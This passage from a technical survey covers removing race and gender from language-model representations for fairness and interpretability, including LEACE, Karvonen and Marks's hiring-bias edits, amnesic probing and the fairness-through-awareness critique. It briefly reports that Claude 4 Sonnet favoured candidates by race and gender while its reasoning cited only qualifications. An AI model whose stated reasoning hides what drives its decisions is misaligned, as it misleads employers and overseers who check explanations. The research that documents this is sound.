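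The proof uses the decision rule to build an adversary that guesses whether each person is a man or a woman. If a rule hires 50% of the men and 30% of the women, the adversary can guess that everyone hired is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. It is right for 50% of the men and 70% of the women, so it scores 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the gap in hiring rates. The best adversary scores at least as high as this one. So if the best adversary scores only 0.05, even a malicious vendor can't create a gap of more than five percentage points. A similar bound holds for equalized odds if the adversary also sees the true label.

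Madras and colleagues tested their method on the insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over 70 as the protected attribute. They froze the encoder and trained classifiers with no fairness constraint to predict ten kinds of insurance claim that had not been used to train the encoder. They measured unfairness by adding the gap in false-positive rates to the gap in false-negative rates. Classifiers trained on the cleaned vectors had the lowest unfairness of the five methods compared on seven of the ten tasks. On average, they were about 20% less unfair than classifiers trained on the raw data.

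In one of the other four methods, Madras and colleagues corrected the decision instead of cleaning the representation. They trained a network to make fair decisions on the original task, then reused its vectors for the new tasks. The fairness did not carry over, and on average the results were about as unfair as with vectors from a network trained without any constraint.

The removal was only partial. A new classifier predicted patients' age group from the cleaned vectors with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% from the unconstrained network's vectors and about 74% from always guessing the same group. The theorem also assumes the best possible adversary, while training produces only a fairly good one. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that nobody can guarantee a representation's fairness without access to the data on which vendors will use it.

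### Editing a finished model

These early methods build fairness into the encoder's training. Today a company usually starts from a language model that someone else trained at great expense, and it may be unable to retrain that model. Methods such as LEACE edit a trained model's vectors without changing its weights.

One edit can also cover many decisions. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), Workday's screening software serves virtually all Fortune 500 companies. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A supplier that large can hardly check every decision its customers make, but it could make one edit to a model they share.

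Correcting decisions one at a time can also miss biases that run in opposite directions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave older models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 identical CVs under different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men, yet most recommended lower pay for women. Equalizing the hiring decisions would not change the recommended salaries. If the representation contained nothing about gender, both gaps would close.

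### Karvonen and Marks on hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for editing a finished model. Karvonen and Marks gave language models real CVs, in most cases changing only the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to invite the candidate to an interview. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. They average their results over the four instructions.

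With simple prompts, the instructions against bias worked, and the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested had racial gaps in interview rates of about two percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, although the prompts still included the instructions against bias. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. With the Meta description, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

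Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases did not cause them.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason step by step before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also demanded the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length, interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the demographic signal reversed its decision on 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned the signal, so an employer who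 checked the explanations would have seen only neutral comments about qualifications.

Instructions were unreliable, and reading the model's reasoning didn't reveal the problem, so Karvonen and Marks edited the model's vectors in four steps.

1. **Group means.** They ran the model on a separate set of short, machine-written decision scenarios with varied names. At each layer, they averaged the vectors over all words for each group, which gave two means, $r_+$ and $r_-$ (for example, for White and Black names).
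2. **Scaled difference.** They subtracted one mean from the other and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with a large spread would not dominate. They then scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction $u$.
3. **Midpoint.** They measured how far each group's mean lies along $u$ and took the value halfway between, $b = \tfrac12(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$.
4. **Shift.** While the model reads a CV, the edit moves every vector to that midpoint:

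$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

The shift happens at every layer and every word, for race and gender together. Afterwards, all vectors have nearly the same value along $u$, whatever the name on the CV. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting that value to zero. This worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero is far from the values their layers normally produce.

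With the edit, the gaps were usually under 1 point and always below 2.5. When there was no bias beforehand, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. It only slightly affected most models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Loss in points | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
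| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

The most important test for the fairness argument used a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line stating that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White and in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this preference, even though Karvonen and Marks had derived the edit from names in an unrelated set of texts. They acknowledge that a college may signal prestige as well as race, but race probably explains at least part of the preference, because an edit built to target race should have had little effect on a preference for prestige.

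The edit doesn't quite meet the condition in the argument, though. LEACE makes the group means equal, but here the second step changes the direction of the difference, and the fourth step removes that changed direction. For the four applicants in the earlier example, the difference between the women's and men's means is (2, 2) before this edit and about (0.4, −0.3) after it, so a linear probe could still do better than a constant guess. Karvonen and Marks say they wanted to neutralise the influence of race and gender on the decision, without necessarily erasing every trace of them. The gaps closed anyway, which suggests the decisions relied mainly on the edited directions. That is an experimental finding about these prompts, and the data-processing inequality doesn't guarantee that it will hold for others.

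The tests also covered only two races and two genders, and most of the prompts lacked the detailed job description that a real screening system would usually have.

### Weaker results in smaller models

Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had published less encouraging results in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had two small open models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, accept or reject invented applicants to universities and jobs, whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. To measure bias, they took the standard deviation of the four decisions for each set of qualifications, averaged these standard deviations and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts two races and rejects the other two.

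Instructions not to discriminate failed even in these simple prompts. One wording raised Gemma's bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, and several others made it reject everyone. LLaMA often responded to the instructions by accepting nearly everyone.

Nguyen and Tan looked for race differently from Karvonen and Marks. They copied part of one applicant's vector into another's, searching for the part whose transfer changes the decision in the same way as swapping the names. In Gemma, they settled on a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 2,048. Copying it gave the same decision as changing the name in about 85% of test cases. To remove the bias, they replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all races.

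| Test of Gemma | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Hiring, with the subspace from admissions | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, race stated in the profile | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.5 |

In the first two rows, bias fell by 57% and 38%. In admissions, the acceptance rate for Black applicants rose from 49.75% to 62.75%, while the rate for White applicants fell from 62% to 57.5%, so Black applicants ended up with the higher rate. LLaMA's bias fell by 32% in admissions, but Nguyen and Tan could not reduce it in hiring.

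The last three rows show how well a subspace fitted to one kind of prompt works on another. The subspace transferred well from admissions to hiring. On the bulleted list, the low bias score is misleading, because the edited model accepted almost nobody of any race. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire vector reduced bias almost as much as averaging the race subspace, so locating race probably contributed little to the improvement. Transfer was even worse in LLaMA. Nguyen and Tan conclude that models may represent race differently from one prompt format to the next, and that each application may need its own edit.

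If Nguyen and Tan's result holds in general, a company can't rely on one edit for many tasks. Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and deliberately took their directions from texts unlike the CVs, yet their edit transferred. Their models were several times larger than Nguyen and Tan's. They also changed one direction per attribute at every layer and word, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at a single layer and only at the last word of the prompt. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters.

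### Evidence from 2026

Karvonen and Marks's edit appears to have no published replication, but several studies from 2026 bear on parts of their result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding that instructions are unreliable. Five models rated 60 CVs in Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and an instruction to ignore gender did not meaningfully reduce the difference.

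Gao and colleagues found the same direction of bias in most newer models, but smaller gaps. They gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 (2023) called back White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by at most 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) had no significant gap for race or gender. The prompts named the firm, the job and the location, but did not describe the company's culture or limit selection to the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks found that adding these kinds of detail brought the gaps back, so a current model that looks fair in this audit could still fail in a more realistic one.

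However, a gap doesn't appear in every test. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a hiring experiment that used some of the same CVs as Karvonen and Marks. Moving the models' vectors along a direction for professional expertise changed how often they hired candidates, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, tried a cruder edit on models of up to 3 billion parameters. They fed the models pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "man" and "woman", and switched off the neurons whose activity changed most. Switching off at most 40 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B preserved 99.49% of its performance on reasoning and knowledge tests, but the bias sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The selection ignored the direction of each neuron's response, so it mixed neurons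 that push towards a stereotype with ones that push against it. Karvonen and Marks's subtraction of group means accounts for direction, which may be one reason their edit worked more consistently.

All these edits require access to the model's internals, so only the company that runs a closed model can edit its representation. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could edit only open models. Hoffstedde and colleagues point out that an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet can do little more than change the prompt or remove information from the CV. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gender effect in their Japanese CVs, although GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests. Removing names would do less for CVs like those of Tan and colleagues, where languages and hobbies reveal the same attributes.

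## The interpretability case: remove a concept and see what changes

The hiring studies removed race or gender as a remedy for bias. Interpretability researchers use the same kind of edit as an experiment to test whether a model uses a concept it encodes, which a probe can't show. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to suggest which parts of a network might matter for a concept, then testing those suggestions by other means, such as interventions.

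### The argument

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Amnesic Probing* that if a model uses a concept for a task, deleting the concept should make the model perform worse. If deleting it makes little or no difference, the concept is not a significant part of how the model does the task.

To run the test, a researcher splits the model at some layer. The lower part, $h$, turns an input $x$ into a vector, and the upper part, $c$, turns the vector into a prediction. With $r$ for the edit that removes the concept, the researcher measures

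$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy of } c(h(x)) - \text{accuracy of } c(r(h(x))).$$

For the biographies, $h$ might be BERT, $c$ the layer that predicts the profession, and $r$ the LEACE formula fitted to gender labels. If the classifier recognises fewer of the male surgeons from the edited vectors, it was probably using gender to recognise them, and if its predictions stay the same, it was not.

The upper part of the model has to stay frozen to test whether the original classifier used the concept. A retrained classifier can learn to work without the concept, so its accuracy only shows whether the concept was necessary. Kim and colleagues retrained their diagnostic classifiers, so their X-ray results show that a classifier can work without linearly encoded information about race, but the original classifiers may still have used it.

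### An audit for gender and race

A fairness auditor also wants to know whether a model's decision depends on gender. The simplest test is to change the name in a text and compare the two decisions, as Karvonen and Marks did with CVs. But signs of gender may appear throughout a text, and an auditor can't change the patient's race in an X-ray. In such cases, the auditor can edit the model's representation instead.

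Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, tested this kind of audit on sentences where they could also change the concept by editing the text. Each sentence came from a template and described a person in one of five moods, and a classifier built on BERT predicted the mood. To find the true effect of gender, they swapped each person's name and pronouns and measured the average change in the classifier's output probabilities. To estimate the effect by removal, they trained a copy of BERT adversarially to forget gender, while also training it to keep race. They then built a second classifier on this copy and compared the two classifiers' predictions on the same sentences. They did the same for race, this time keeping gender, and also tried nullspace projection, which protects no other concept.

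| Concept | Correlation with mood in the data | True effect | Estimate from the adversarial copy | Estimate from nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | None | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

The adversarial copy's estimates were all within 0.04 of the true effect. In the uncorrelated data, the estimate of race's effect from nullspace projection was about 40 times the true size, so an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the classifier depended heavily on race when it hardly did. Feder and colleagues suspect that the projection also deleted information about other concepts. But they used a different type of classifier with the projection, which may account for some of the discrepancy.

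Observing the classifier without editing anything would not have revealed the effect of gender either. In the uncorrelated data, its average predictions for women and men differed by only 0.02. The true effect was more than twice as large in the strongly correlated data, but the true-positive-rate gap, the usual measure for the biographies, was 0.003 in both datasets. This can happen because a classifier can use gender and still be right equally often for women and men.

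### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues applied the argument to grammar. BERT's last layer produces a vector for each word of a text, and a prediction layer turns that vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers edited the vectors between these two layers. In their main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94%.

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties, one at a time. Two were part-of-speech labels, one with 12 categories and the other with 45. The dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. The named-entity label marks words that are part of the name of a person, an organisation and so on. The last two were whether a word starts a phrase and whether it ends one. For each property, they ran nullspace projection until a linear probe did at most one point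 better than always guessing the most common label.

Almost any edit to a network's vectors can lower its accuracy, so the BERT experiment included a control that removed an equal number of random directions. If that did as much harm, the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used the removed property. A second control tested whether the projection had deleted something besides the property. It attached the correct label to each edited vector, as a short list of extra numbers, and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing label was enough to explain the loss.

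| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions | With the label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
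| Phrase start | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Removing coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. It cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than five points. Restoring the label raised accuracy to 97.3%, higher than at the start because the extra label and the retraining add three or four points even when the vectors are unedited. Some of the recovery may also come from the retrained layer adapting to the edited vectors.

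Probes predicted phrase boundaries with about 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing phrase boundaries slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt BERT's predictions. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can easily detect a property that plays no part in the final prediction.

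The result for dependency labels is much weaker. The projection removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, so little information of any kind remained. Removing random directions reduced accuracy nearly as much, and restoring the label did not recover the lost accuracy. Elazar and colleagues still count dependency labels among the properties BERT uses, but this comparison gives that conclusion little support.

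They repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. On conjunctions such as "and" it fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one sentence, BERT predicted "rotate" where it had previously predicted "and". In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. These are the errors to expect from a model that has lost part-of-speech information, and general damage would not obviously produce the same pattern.

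*Probing via Prompting* describes a similar test on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The test removes all but 48 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Again, the ranking of properties by importance did not match the ranking by probe accuracy. Part of speech was the easiest property to read, but removing the heads for named entities did the most harm. But these differences are small compared with the damage from removing that many heads at all. Removing random heads raised GPT-2's loss from 3.42 to 6.94, and removing the heads for a property raised it to between 7.04 and 7.64.

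### How a more precise edit changed the answer

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE*, with 18 categories and visible words, editing one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions, but a probe could still do better than guessing. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, because the mean vectors of 18 groups can differ in at most 17 independent directions.

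The two methods gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. Nullspace projection did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE made little difference before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, and that the peak at layer 6 is hard to attribute to part of speech because nullspace projection removes hundreds of dimensions.

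In the original study, Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11. They removed coarse part of speech from one layer at a time, with the words visible, and accuracy fell by 41 points at that layer. They compared each removal with the removal of the same number of random directions, while the random baseline in *LEACE* removed only 18. Nullspace projection can apparently give the right answer if the control is as destructive as the edit. The answer also depends on the task. When the target word was hidden, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12.

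If a researcher edits only one layer, later layers may reconstruct the concept. Belrose and colleagues could apply LEACE to every layer because it changes the vectors so little. They report that nullspace projection at several layers, by contrast, reduces a model's output to gibberish. In their procedure, called concept scrubbing, they fit and apply an edit at the first layer, run the edited vectors through the next layer, fit a new edit there, and continue to the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes the input to later layers, so edits fitted to the original model might not remove the whole concept.

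They scrubbed part of speech from two families of open language models, LLaMA and Pythia. They measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. For comparison, they scrubbed the models with an older method, spectral attribute removal, which also equalizes the group means but ignores correlations between the coordinates.

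| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech removed with the older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random removal did almost no harm, so the models seem to depend on part of speech. But the size of the effect varies with the method. Both methods remove everything a linear probe could find about part of speech, so the additional 1.5 bits that LLaMA 7B loses with the older method presumably come from other information that the older method destroys. A researcher with only that method would have greatly overestimated the model's reliance on part of speech.

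LEACE may also overstate how much the model relies on part of speech. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B's loss is 3.20 bits per byte, worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that predicts from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still beat that baseline. The extra loss may come from damage to other information, or from layers malfunctioning on vectors unlike those they were trained on.

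### When a change does not prove reliance

Removing random directions only partly controls for damage. The number of directions is the same, but those a probe finds may account for more of the variation in the vectors than random ones do. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline for experiments that switch off whole blocks of an image model, namely a meaningless change of the same size in the same place. Probes are also prone to pick up features that merely correlate with the concept, and no random control can rule out that the edit removed one of these.

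Another reply is to predict exactly what should change and what should not. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets several conditions that must all hold. Removing the features that supposedly detect grammatical errors must affect ungrammatical sentences more than removing random features does, and it must leave grammatical sentences almost unaffected. An edit that damages the model in general would fail the second condition.

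*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) applies the same idea to nullspace projection. The model reads which objects are in a box and that someone removes one of them. Probes find a "remove" tag in the vectors. If the model uses the tag, erasing it should make the removed object reappear in the model's answer alongside the others. Of the tags tested, only the "remove" tag at the word for the object had this effect when erased. General damage would be unlikely to bring back just the missing object.

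Another objection is that removal produces vectors the model has never processed. An English noun is either singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to a vector without grammatical number. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared deleting a concept with switching it to its other value in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* BERT had to complete sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". They scored each edit on completeness (how fully it changed the subject's number) and selectivity (how well it preserved the other noun's number). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low.

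Nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, so its reliability was 0.46. AlterRep uses the same probes but moves each vector to the other side of their boundaries, so that a singular subject is represented as plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, so its reliability was 0.83. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem with nullspace projection is trying to produce a vector without grammatical number at all, rather than the particular way it does so. Their measurements may have the same problem, because the probes used to measure completeness had not been trained on such vectors either.

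Earlier critics of removal showed that a model can often recover a deleted concept if someone retrains it. That matters less for interpretability, because the question is what the existing model does without retraining.

Deleting a concept and switching it test slightly different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares removal with activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of one input's representation into another's. Removal tests whether the information is necessary for the model's behaviour, and patching tests whether it is sufficient. In a gender audit, switching is closer to what the auditor wants to know, because a discrimination complaint normally compares a woman with a man, not with a person of no gender. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their method deletes the concept, while the true effect they compare their estimates with comes from swapping it.

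Patching can produce unnatural vectors too. Suppose the vectors for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods produce such vectors. An unnatural vector is harmless if the rest of the network ignores the direction in which it departs from natural ones. But it can also activate a pathway that no natural input would, and the network may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses. Grant and colleagues propose, as a first step, a training penalty that keeps edited vectors closer to natural ones.

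To measure how serious this danger is, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an unnatural edit could activate them. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see whether an edit had worked only because of them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", an edited vector's distance from its nearest natural neighbours was a misleading guide to these cases, because edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than other edits were.

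This weakens the common defence that edited vectors stay close to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that its edited vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, well within the natural range. The paper also makes the better argument that edits at several positions in the text moved the vectors about equally far, but only edits at one position had the effect.

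Liu and Chen had more success with a test further along the network. They hold the later neurons to the values they take in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on unnatural activity in these neurons. The figure was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where an algorithm searched for an effective edit outside the directions that carry the real signal. The method often missed planted pathways that kept every neuron within its natural range, so the true rates could be higher. All these edits swapped or shifted a concept's value, and the rates for deletion may differ.

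### When no change does not prove independence

If removing a concept has no effect, that result holds only for the layer where the researcher removed it. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not lower its accuracy, but removing it from the middle layers did when the target word was hidden. BERT apparently uses this information only before the last layer.

Later layers can also rebuild a concept that an edit removes, using the nonlinear traces that nullspace projection and LEACE leave behind. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Removing the concept from every layer makes rebuilding it harder, but a layer could still use the nonlinear traces without putting the concept back into linear form.

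Networks may also have backup components that compensate when the main ones are removed. In a standard test, GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for this, yet Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues find such backups by removing the main heads first and then looking for heads whose removal does more damage than it did before.

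*The Hydra Effect* (2023) expresses the idea as $y = x + f$, where $y$ is the output, $x$ is the main part's contribution and $f$ is the backup's. While $x$ is intact, $f$ is zero. When a researcher deletes $x$, $f$ takes on the value $x$ had, so $y$ doesn't change and the main part appears to have been useless.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and gradually weakened the main signal instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. But 68 of the 81 later directions they tested responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those were already counteracting it before it was weakened. If a later part always cancels 40% of the main signal, deleting that signal reduces the output by only 60% of the signal's strength,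 because the cancellation disappears too. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's "Mary and John" circuit. On either account, deleting a part changes the output by less than that part contributes.

This objection is weaker against removing a concept than against removing a component. Later layers receive only the vectors from the layer before, so if an edit completely deletes gender from all of those vectors, neither the main component nor any backup in those layers can use it. Backups remain a problem if the edit is incomplete or covers only some of the words.

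Backup circuits also don't turn up everywhere. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in four models for a second circuit that could distinguish living from non-living things once the first was removed. The search found almost nothing, although it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from its null results. Switching off attention heads, flattening their attention patterns and switching off other parts of the layers all failed to reduce a biological model's ability to predict how cells respond to a disturbance. The paper explains this by saying that the relevant information is spread across the whole network, so no single removal can eliminate it.

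## The case for keeping the attribute and regulating the decision

Critics of the fairness argument for removal would let the model keep the protected attribute and regulate the decision instead. The argument assumes that a decision about a person should not depend on a protected attribute. The critics reject this as a general rule, arguing that some decisions are fair only if the decision-maker knows which group a person belongs to, and that hiding the group can create new unfairness.

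### Questions where the group matters

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a fair model must recognise when a difference between groups matters, an ability they call difference awareness. In their example, a clothing shop forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The shop may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap to an interview, but it can't treat a hijab the same way, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

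They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups identically. They also distinguish benchmarks by what they ask for:

- **Descriptive** benchmarks ask about facts, such as what the law allows the shop to do.
- **Normative** benchmarks ask for a value judgement, so they have to state the value behind the expected answer. In one question, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair arrive at a lawyer's office. The model has to judge which of them it would be more harmful to assume couldn't understand the discussion. The expected answer is the man in the wheelchair, because that assumption repeats a stereotype.
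- **Correlation** benchmarks measure associations, such as the jobs a model suggests after "the woman worked as" and "the man worked as". They leave open whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it should be.

More than half of the earlier benchmarks were of the correlation type. Wang and colleagues avoided it and built four descriptive and four normative benchmarks with 2,000 questions each, 16,000 in total. In half of the questions the correct answer singles out a group, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. They report two scores:

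$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+F}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions where the groups differ, $A$ is the number of those the model gets right, and $F$ is the number of times it singles out a group when it should treat the groups alike. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 such questions right and wrongly singles out a group 200 times scores 0.6 on DiffAware and 0.75 on the other measure. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware, and guessing scores about a third on both measures.

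Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older fairness tests, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models standard instructions against bias, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, especially on the normative questions. Even factual answers got worse, except on a benchmark about which religious groups could claim asylum. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to consider group differences raised DiffAware on the normative questions, but the models also singled out groups when they shouldn't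 have.

These models are now old, and some of the "correct" normative answers are disputable, for example by people who reject affirmative action. Wang and colleagues also tested prompts rather than edits to a model's vectors. But complete removal would be worse in this respect because, by the data-processing inequality, a model whose vectors contained no information about religion could not treat the hijab differently on religious grounds, even where the law requires it.

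### Fairness through awareness

The theory behind this view is older than most removal methods. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) rejected what they called "fairness through blindness" in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which made the proposal that Zemel and colleagues later built their fair representations on. In their example, the most talented students tend to go into engineering in one group and finance in the other. An employer that looks for talent among economics graduates and ignores group membership will hire the wrong people from the first group, even if it hires equal shares of both groups.

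Dwork and colleagues propose that a decision should treat similar people similarly. A regulator or civil rights organisation would publish a metric $d(x, y)$, which measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If $M(x)$ is person $x$'s probability of a positive decision, the rule is

$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x, y).$$

If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart on the similarity metric, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. The metric can take group membership into account, for instance by placing the best engineering students of one group close to the best finance students of the other.

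This rule doesn't guarantee demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues proved that it keeps the groups' selection rates close only if the groups are similarly distributed under the metric. For groups that are not, they propose "fair affirmative action", which imposes equal rates and keeps the similarity rule within each group but relaxes it between groups.

The main difficulty, as Dwork and colleagues concede, is obtaining the similarity metric. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) reduces the problem by protecting similar subpopulations instead of every pair of individuals, so it needs only a small random sample of the metric's values. Someone still has to decide how similar the people in that sample are, which is the morally contested step.

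### Correcting for an attribute while hiding it

LEACE uses the protected attribute only to fit its formula. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) criticise a closely related family of algorithms. These algorithms use the attribute in training to equalise selection rates, but the classifier they produce doesn't receive it as an input.

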